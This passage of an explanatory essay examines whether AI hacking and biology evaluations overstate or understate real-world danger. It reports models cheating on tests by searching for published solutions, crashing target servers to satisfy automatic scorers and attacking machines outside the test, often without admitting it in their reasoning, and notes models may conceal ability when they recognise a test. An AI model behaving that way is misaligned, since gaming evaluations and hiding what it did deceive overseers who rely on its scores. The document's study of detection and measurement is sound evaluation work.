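The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found far less use of online solutions when it searched its old test records. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past competitions, it identified three cases where GPT-5 used an online solution and one where its predecessor o3 did. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded this way. Part of the difference may be that the CTFusion agent had a built-in search tool, while CAISI's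 agents had to improvise one from general programming tools.

Leakage in training is much harder to detect than leakage during the test, which shows up in the record of the agent's actions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of contamination, kinds of access to the model and stages of training. Testers therefore rely on private or newly written questions to prevent leakage. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good, and Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because developers' own tests were private.

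### Training for the test and beating the scorer

Training a model on a test's format can raise its score even if none of the test's questions leak. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that practice with the structure of CTF challenges would improve results whatever the model's real ability. O'Brien and colleagues measured a similar effect by further training their models on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from a general benchmark. Scores on the WMDP questions without shortcuts rose by about 2 points. Those models had already seen millions of instruction-following exercises, so the effect of a first exposure could be larger.

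Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. CAISI has a partly private set of challenges in which the agent must exploit a known software flaw, and an automatic scorer checks whether the target server shows the expected effect, such as going offline. Several models overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw. At least 4.8% of runs on this set succeeded by such means. Keeping challenges private did not prevent this, because the fault lay in the scoring. Overloading a server is still a kind of attack, but a much cruder one than the test was meant to measure.

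The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking a machine that was not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. These figures don't measure how far scores are inflated, because many attempts fail and AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing results. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheating remains in its published scores. But AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

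Testers have to examine a model's actions to tell whether it cheated, because AISI found that models often didn't admit what they had done and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. CAISI had too many records for people to read, so it used AI models to search them and had people confirm the successful cases (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend planting "canaries", random strings in places where an honest solver has no reason to look. If an agent's output contains one, the tester knows not to trust the score.

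In hacking tests, however, cheating is also evidence of ability. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to read the answers has found and exploited a real weakness, perhaps a harder one than the puzzle contained. Discarding the run corrects the score for that puzzle, but concluding that the agent can't hack would be a worse mistake than leaving the score uncorrected.

### A puzzle that always has a solution

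Even an honestly earned flag comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The fictional bookshop from the first section shows several of them:

- The contestant knows that the site has a weakness, because somebody put it there. An intruder looking at a real shop may spend days searching for something that doesn't exist.
- The site is small and everything on it might matter, whereas a real company's network contains thousands of irrelevant files and machines.
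- The flag confirms success. A real intruder has to judge whether a stolen password is valid, or whether a file is worth taking.
- Nobody is defending the site, so no one changes the password or disconnects the machine halfway through.
- Being noticed costs nothing. The contestant can try hundreds of noisy approaches that would get a real intruder locked out or traced.
- The contest ends at the flag, before the intruder has to turn access into money or damage.

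Suppose an agent solves 70% of such puzzles (the figures here are invented). If only one real shop in four has a weakness the agent could find, and defenders stop half the attacks that would otherwise work, its success rate against real shops is 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 9%. The puzzle score overstates success against any particular shop by a factor of eight. But an attacker who doesn't care which shop they rob can try a thousand and expect to break into almost 90. Hackers without AI face the same obstacles, so these needn't change uplift as a ratio, unless agents are easier to detect than people.

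Nobody seems to have measured the effect of each simplification separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) provides a partial comparison. The model solved 73% of expert-level CTF tasks but completed a simulated attack on a whole company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, so its length alone could explain the lower rate.

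### From a hacking score to real-world risk

More realistic puzzles would not satisfy every critic. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that risk depends on what a model can do, how often attackers would use it and how much damage would follow. A test score covers the first, but only part of the second. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill and gets past defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the method is new and whether it lets people attack who could not have done so before.

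Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Studies had shown that models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell sharply that year when a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what limited the scammers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of fluent writing doesn't measure what makes a phishing email work.

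Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their framework to people who use a chatbot as an assistant during an attack. They wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of the time, and were right on 52%, 55% and 33% of the questions respectively. The researchers rated the danger as moderate, lower than those numbers alone might suggest, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill and didn't make much larger operations possible.

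Lukošiūtė and Swanda based that rating on their own judgement of each factor, without data on attackers. The phishing figures are also weak evidence about later years because, as they acknowledge, criminals may take time to adopt a tool. But the gap they describe is common. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how bad a failure would be.

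Models have changed a lot since the critique appeared. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level CTF task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. An agent that sometimes takes over a simulated network by itself is also a different tool from a chatbot that answers half of an intruder's questions correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that greater accuracy or automation would raise their estimate of the risk, so their "moderate" rating is no longer much of a guide to current models. Their argument about what can be inferred from test scores still applies, because evidence about how many criminals will use a model, and what they will do with it, has to come from actual attacks.

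### Distorted levels and distorted trends

These features may matter little to someone who mainly wants to know how fast the danger is growing. If an artifact adds the same number of points to every model's score, the differences between models are still correct. The simplifications in CTF challenges have roughly this effect, because no model has to face a defender. Blind guessing distorts the trend a little, since it shrinks every difference by a quarter and so makes progress look slower.

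Leakage may raise the scores of newer models more than those of older ones. Write-ups accumulate, so a model trained in 2026 has had more chance than one trained in 2024 to see the solutions to a 2023 competition. Part of its improvement may come from remembering them. Looking up answers during the test may also increase with ability, since the only models that CAISI caught succeeding at it on Cybench were o3 and GPT-5, both recent and capable. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, but it warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

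The evidence on multiple-choice shortcuts is mixed. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, the filtered and unfiltered models were 24 points apart on the shortcut questions and only 8.5 apart on the rest. The shortcuts therefore didn't raise both models' scores equally, although the gap on the remaining questions may have been small because they were too hard for either small model. Balepur and colleagues' results on newer models are more reassuring, because they suggest that better use of shortcuts is unlikely to be the main source of the gains from reasoning. Letting a model reason before answering significantly improved its accuracy in 25 of 36 comparisons when it was given the whole question, but in only 15 of 36 when it was given the options alone.

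Even an accurate trend doesn't show when a model will cross a threshold unless the model's current level is also measured accurately. But an error in the level shifts the predicted date less when progress is fast. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose that, because test conditions are easy, models complete tasks ten times longer than they could against a defended company. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so at that pace the tests would show models crossing a threshold about 16 months too early. At the 8-month doubling time AISI had estimated in November 2025, the same error would put the crossing more than two years too early.

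## The case that tests understate: what testers fail to draw out and attackers can

A score of 40% on a hacking test means that the model solved 40% of the puzzles with the tools, time and instructions the testers gave it. Other people might get more out of the same model. People who think tests understate the danger usually begin their case with *elicitation*, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. Testers have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as they have the model. Attackers can also choose their targets, and some are already skilled.

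### Longer runs

The clearest measurements come from AISI, which has varied how much computation an agent may use before a hacking test ends. It counts computation in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent uses tokens as it opens files, runs commands and reasons about the results. If it reaches the limit without finding the flag, the tester records a failure.

AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, in estimated human expert time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models it tested. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time comes from tests with the lower limit. At that pace, a sevenfold gain would take about 13 months. A sevenfold understatement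 would cancel most of the tenfold overstatement supposed in the previous section for easy test conditions.

A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks most, because agents need more tokens for work that takes people longer. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. No model completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

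Attackers can afford to give agents longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments. Each doubling of AISI's token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which is a serious expense for a tester who has to run many tasks several times each, but not for someone attacking one company.

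Even a limit of 50 million tokens may be too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models AISI ran on 71 CTF challenges were still improving when they reached that limit. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a low limit understates how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are now.

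The case is weaker outside hacking. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI found that going far beyond the usual limit added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it wasn't. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent that tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, whereas someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the advice was wrong. The measurements are therefore good evidence that short tests understate hacking ability, but they are little evidence about biological weapons.

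### Better tools and further training

Attackers can also improve the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested a publicly downloadable model on puzzles from a high school hacking competition. It solved 58% in a single attempt. With less than $36 of extra computation, they raised its success rate by more than 40%, to above 80%. Repeating the attempts helped, and letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure helped more. Training it on 33 of its own successful runs also improved its results on puzzles it had not seen. None of these methods needed help from an expert or a stronger model.

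The model was small and the puzzles were easy, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage gain from the best models of 2026. But testers have seen large gains on harder tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest private tasks was close to zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late that year. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and *scaffolding* (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work), without separating their contributions. Tests that used only the scaffolding available in mid-2025 may therefore have missed part of what the models of the time could do.

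David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told the news site Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. They did it with extra training and human expertise, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has a reason to advertise its agents.

In biology, the same options include giving the model web search, training it on specialist data and supplying useful background with each question. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls test scores "typically lower bounds on capability" for this reason. But they aren't lower bounds on uplift, because a novice may be unable to use most of what the model can provide.

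### Refusals and hidden ability

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If testers leave this training and other safeguards in place, they may count refusals as wrong answers:

measured score = (1 − share of questions refused) × accuracy on the rest

For example, a model that refuses 40% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly scores 48%. Someone who sees only the score could think the model knows much less than it does.

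*Mind the Mitigation Gap* illustrates how little refusals reveal about what a model knows. It compares four models from 2024 on WMDP's chemistry questions and on realistic dangerous requests that its researchers wrote from the same material. OpenAI's o1, among the most knowledgeable of the four, answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%. Both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, so a tester who used only the requests would have thought them about equally harmless. The comparison was a proof of concept, not a full safety evaluation, but it shows that a model can score low either because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it.

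A score measured with safeguards on can be a good estimate of what an ordinary customer can get from a company's website. It understates the danger if an attacker can get past the safeguards, steal the model or find an equally capable one without them. An attacker may only have to wait for an equally capable model to be released. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model released for anyone to download in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrower hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February of that year. For those tasks, the closed model's safeguards had delayed access to that level of ability by about four months.

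Testers can avoid counting refusals by using a "helpful-only" version of a model, which developers train to comply with every request, but *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some of these versions still refuse.

A model may also recognise a test and conceal some of its ability. SecureBio calls this an increasingly important and unsolved source of uncertainty, and there is no settled estimate of how much it lowers scores.

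### Tests that have become too easy

Once models get nearly everything right, a test is *saturated* and better models can't score much higher. AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks has reached this point. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. With no token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models, knowing that this understates what they can do.

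A harder test helps only for a while. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier simulated networks and no planted weaknesses. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

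Those scores of 0% and 100% don't show how close the first model came to succeeding or how much harder a network the second could have handled. AISI's surprise is evidence of a bad forecast more than of a biased test, since the test correctly showed that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve it. But a government that took the 0% to mean the model was far from succeeding would have had very little warning.

In biology, AISI finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Passing the expert score is a natural cut-off for concern, but it does not show how far past that score a later model has gone.

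Saturation makes it hard to judge whether a model has reached the next threshold up, because the developer can no longer tell a model that gives some help from one that gives much more. It doesn't make a dangerous model look safe at a cut-off the model has already passed, where the developer should already be treating the capability as one it can't rule out.

### Planning and persistence

Most hacking tests use separate puzzles, while a real operation may take an expert weeks or months, as Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* points out. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that testing separate tasks leads people to underestimate the risk, because a model can perform each task well and still fail to put them together. That reasoning seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a test that hides a model's failures makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

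A better argument is that separate tasks also leave out persistence. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one (the figures are invented). If it gets a single try at each step, it completes the attack only 3% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times). If it can recognise a failure and try once more, with the same chance as before, it completes each step 99% of the time and the attack 72% of the time. A test of single steps would record 90% in both cases, greatly overstating what the first agent could do and moderately overstating what the second could do. A developer watching that score could therefore miss a large increase in danger when a new model learned to recover from mistakes.

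Tests of whole attacks measure this better, but a pass-or-fail result can still leave out useful help. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step range, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts but completed 22 steps on average. In the other seven attempts, a skilled person might have got the model past the point where it was stuck. The run would then have saved that person many hours of work, even though the test counts it as a failure.

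Pass-or-fail results also leave out speed, which let the skilled attacker in the first section's example try five times as many targets.

### Choosing the target

Suppose an attacker doesn't mind which company they rob and tries 50, with a 5% chance of success against each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of at least one success. The average number of successes would be 2.5, which is a score of 5% on a test made up of those 50 companies.

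This calculation is about danger, and it takes another step to get to uplift, because people without AI can also try many targets. Suppose their chance is 1% per company:

| Invented case, 50 independent targets | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success per target | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| Chance of at least one success | 39% | 92% | 53 points | 2.3 |
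| Expected number of successes | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

The difference per target greatly understates the gain in the chance of at least one success. The ratio per target overstates that gain, because the unaided attacker already had a fair chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. It exactly matches the ratio of expected successes.

An average also hides differences between targets. The 5% could come from 45 companies that are completely safe and five that each have a 50% chance of being breached. An attacker who can tell which five are weak would have a 97% chance of breaching at least one by attacking each once. A model that is good at finding the weak ones gives help that the average score across fixed targets doesn't reflect.

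The 92% figure rests on a weak assumption, that the attack's success or failure at one company is independent of its result at the others. Many companies use the same software, and a method that fails against one may fail against all the others that use it. Suppose the 50 companies fall into five groups of ten, and an attack works on either all or none of the companies in a group. The chance of at least one success falls to 23%, because the attacker has only five independent chances. The expected number of successes is still 2.5, so the attacker will more often break into no companies but will sometimes break into ten or more.

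A failed attempt can also reduce an attacker's later chances. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can try repeatedly under the same conditions, such as a copied file, from those that change after a failure, such as a login page that locks the account. Against the second kind, the attacker may get only one good try. An alarm at one company could also bring in the police. If one failed attempt in 20 ended the whole campaign, the chance of succeeding against at least one of the 50 independent targets would fall from 92% to 51%, which is still ten times the test score.

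### People who already have skills

Many thresholds and trials focus on novices. This is reasonable because novices greatly outnumber experts, so a model that made them dangerous would create many new potential attackers. But AI may add more harm by helping a few skilled people than by helping many novices.

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt some harmful project, and AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Ten skilled people also attempt it, and AI raises their chance from 20% to 50%. Expected successes rise from one to three among the novices and from two to five among the skilled people. A perfect trial of novices would measure a threefold gain but miss three of the five additional successes. With 10,000 novices, the trial would miss only three of 23, and nobody knows how large either group really is.

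Skilled users may also benefit earlier, while models still make mistakes that would mislead a beginner. SecureBio's writer guesses that the first people to carry out an AI-enabled biological attack will have been almost capable of it already and needed only a little help. If so, testers who wait for complete beginners to succeed will notice the danger late. Irregular makes a similar point about hacking, and its evidence includes a 2025 intrusion in which a skilled team used a model to work faster.

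The dispute is partly about what the tests are for. A trial with people who have basic technical training can be accurate for Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold and still miss most of the increase in danger, if that increase comes from helping more skilled people. Skilled people might instead gain very little, because they already know much of what a model could tell them. A written test can't settle this, because it leaves them little room to improve their scores.

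### Would attackers do better than testers?

All of this assumes that attackers can get at least as much out of a model as testers do, and many probably can't. AISI has staff who specialise in running agents, and it gets models with their safeguards off. McFadyen and colleagues think scores with large token budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and scores with small budgets about people with fewer resources. A score at 50 million tokens could therefore overstate what a casual criminal would achieve with a model and understate what an intelligence service could.

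Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy as $168, so money doesn't seem to be what holds the casual criminal back. Getting the model without safeguards would be much harder, but models that anyone can download keep improving. Wei and colleagues' methods were also largely automatic, so a criminal would not need AISI's expertise to copy some of the gains. Testers have to stop when they publish, but better scaffolding for the same model may appear months later.

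Unreliability is a more serious problem. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that models still invented weaknesses, and that people had to check their output. The models also struggled to keep a plan going in large, untidy environments. That description is already somewhat out of date. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and it broke in without a planted route. But the simulated network was small, with no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that most companies have.

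It also had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Not every company has such a team. When AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. One product in one exercise is weak evidence. After repeating a study of novices with AI agents, the research organisation RAND called for tests with active defenders (RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

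AISI says its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the models' ability, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results. But the results don't set a floor on the models' success against real companies, because a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. AISI also didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

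## The view that a biased test is still usable: ruling out danger and correcting the score

People who want to keep using proxy tests despite their bias argue that a test can rule out danger if they know it errs on the high side, and that they can correct its score if they also know by how much. For example, if a kitchen scale reads up to 200 grams too high, a parcel that registers 1.9 kilograms is certainly under the post office's two-kilogram limit, while one that registers 2.1 could be over or under. Someone who knows that the scale reads exactly 200 grams too high can subtract the error.

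### What a low score shows

If a test is easier than the harmful task, and the task can't be done without the skill being tested, a model that fails the test would fail at the task too. A model that passes might still fail at the task because the task has other difficulties. Ho and Berg reason this way about biology benchmarks. They treat a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score as very ambiguous.

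An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose one in five new models could give a novice dangerous help, and a tester uses an easy test to identify them.

| Invented case | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy test, good elicitation | 2% | 70% | 0.7% | 45% |
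| Same test, poor elicitation | 20% | 80% | 6% | 50% |
| Test that nearly every model passes | 1% | 5% | 5% | 21% |

In the first case, out of 1,000 models, 4 of the 200 dangerous ones fail, along with 560 of the 800 harmless ones. Failing therefore cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 0.7% (4 of 564). Passing raises it only to 45%, so a model that passes is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

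### How a low score can mislead

The argument has two conditions: the harm must require the tested skill, and the testers must have got close to the model's best performance.

One test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report that accompanied the model's release) shows how the first condition can fail. The test uses four parts of LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse benchmark that includes ProtocolQA, and a model must match people on all four to reach the threshold. Opus 4 matched or beat them on three but fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting scientific figures, so it did not reach the threshold. But a person working in a laboratory can often read a figure without help, so a model that is bad at figures may still give useful advice on everything else. Anthropic ran many other tests and did not use this one to clear the model.

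The condition also fails if there is an easier way to cause the harm. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think the simplest path to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a model could fail every question about advanced virology and still help someone along that path.

A test can also be too hard for a low score to rule out danger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic set its cut-off at the specialists' average of 22%. A lower score is evidence that a model is not a specialist-level adviser, but a less capable model might still give a novice enough help to do harm.

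The previous section's evidence on elicitation casts doubt on the second condition. SecureBio writes that "rule-outs are only as good as the elicitation behind them". In the invented table, if poor elicitation makes dangerous models fail ten times as often, the chance that a failing model is dangerous rises from 0.7% to 6%. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench without search or specialist biology software, both of which an attacker could use.

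Good elicitation doesn't always mean using a model's best result, though. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on SecureBio's questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The average score was 0.45 out of 1, but it rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. In hacking, where an agent can often check its answer by trying it, the best-of-many score would be closer to what an attacker gets.

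Developers also have a motive to elicit dangerous abilities poorly. A company works hard to get a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities saves it the trouble of adding safeguards. SecureBio worries that a company could suppress a model's performance on such a test while its underlying ability kept growing. The rule-out argument is weakest in this situation because it relies entirely on low scores.

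### Why some people prefer a test that overstates

How many false alarms to accept in order to avoid missing a real danger depends on what each error costs. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, safeguards are worth adding when the chance of danger *p* is high enough that:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. A model that fails the well-run test in the table has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, which is below that threshold. If the test was poorly elicited, the chance after a fail is 6%, so safeguards are still worth adding.

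SecureBio thinks missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, since a miss could mean a biological attack. It ranks the evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers, from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Each tier costs more or comes later than the one before. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, whereas a large laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers might repeat one yearly but not for every new model. Even after an attack, investigators would struggle to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI. Someone who refuses to act on model tests therefore accepts the risk of a miss until better evidence arrives.

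A test's place in the ranking doesn't reliably show how well it can rule out danger. A laboratory trial can miss a real effect because it has too few participants, stops too soon or sets the wrong task. SecureBio warns that people may take a result to mean "no risk" when it shows only that the design couldn't detect the risk. Vaccaro and colleagues would require trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a gain of the size that matters, such as a fivefold one. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the results exclude a worrying gain. Results from small trials often can't. A model's failure on an easy, well-run quiz may therefore be better evidence of safety than a trial in which it made no visible difference to a handful of people in a laboratory, even though the trial ranks higher.

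If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 0.1%, and failing any single test in the table would not be enough to clear a model. Two independent fails on the best of those tests would bring the chance of danger down to about 0.02%. But real tests are rarely independent, because poor elicitation or hidden ability would lower both scores. Someone who thinks misses are that bad should probably skip the test and add safeguards to every capable model.

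### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic's policy treated missing a dangerous model as a worse error than adding unnecessary safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to strengthen its safeguards when a model reached a threshold, or when it had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

In May 2025 Anthropic evaluated two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. For several tests, it had set a lower cut-off to rule out danger and an upper one to signal that the model might have reached ASL-3. Scores between the two called for more study. For the virology scores below, the model had five attempts.

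| Test | Rules danger out | Signals danger | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial with people (ratio) | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | none set | at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. That caution seems right, because each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the ratio would have been 2.9 if the group without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%. However, every participant made at least one critical error, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

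Anthropic did clear Sonnet 4, although it scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks and had beaten the specialists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic considered the cut-offs in both decisions but ultimately relied on its own judgement, which was stricter than the cut-offs in one case and more lenient in the other.

Anthropic had other reasons for the safeguards besides the tests. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions outside testers who found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. It adds that the company wanted to practise running the protections before it needed them.

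OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's ASL-3 thresholds very similar because both concern meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background.

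Once a company has stopped trying to rule out one level of danger, it can still try to rule out the next. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for the updated version of Opus 4, has a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". But rule-outs get harder as models improve. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 2026 policy that puts less emphasis on yes-or-no cut-offs and more on an overall assessment of risk. According to the notes, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, whereas in 2025 its position was only that it couldn't rule the danger out.

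### Epoch AI's objections

Ho and Berg wrote their review for the research organisation Epoch AI a few weeks after the Opus 4 decision. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in its decision, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. Some of their objections matter more than others when a test is meant to rule danger out.

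Ho and Berg point out that no developer's tests covered the main physical obstacles, such as getting into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting notice. This is a strong objection to treating a high score as proof of danger. It does little to weaken the case for ruling out danger from a low score, because that argument requires the test to be easier than the real task, and leaving out obstacles makes it easier. Ho and Berg still suspect that requiring physical tests of every model sets the bar too high.

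Saturation is a more serious problem. In the third row of the invented table, where nearly every model passes, the chance of danger after a pass is 21%, almost the same as before the test. Ho and Berg found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks. They also dispute Anthropic's description of the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. Anthropic had called it saturated because its models already beat the specialists. Both descriptions are defensible, because the test could still measure progress but, by Anthropic's own cut-off, could no longer rule out danger from a new model.

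The most damaging objection to rule-outs is that developers disclose too little about their tests. An outsider who reads that a model scored low needs to know how hard the testers tried, and developers often didn't say. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme for its planning trial or explain where the 2.8 and 5 came from. It still disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

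Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge contains weapons knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. They also suggest that developers state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

### What false alarms cost

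Anthropic's new safeguards included filters that scan users' questions and the model's replies, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic said the filters would inevitably block some legitimate work, and it set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted. The filters also made the model more expensive to run. If Opus 4 was harmless, blocking those questions and running the extra computation had no benefit.

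These drawbacks are small compared with a pandemic, so the precautionary decisions look sensible. But the comparison depends on the safeguard. A narrow filter inconveniences some biologists, while withholding a model from everyone also takes away all its ordinary uses, so a correspondingly higher chance of danger is needed to justify it.

An easy test also can't show when to lift protections. Each new model tends to score higher than the last, so once one has passed, its successors will too. Anthropic said it might lift the protections on Opus 4 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold, but that would take evidence from something harder than the tests that prompted them. In September 2025, the company was still applying the protections to the Opus 4 models and was helping to pay for a larger laboratory trial (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source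 of biorisk?*, 2025).

### Turning scores into probabilities

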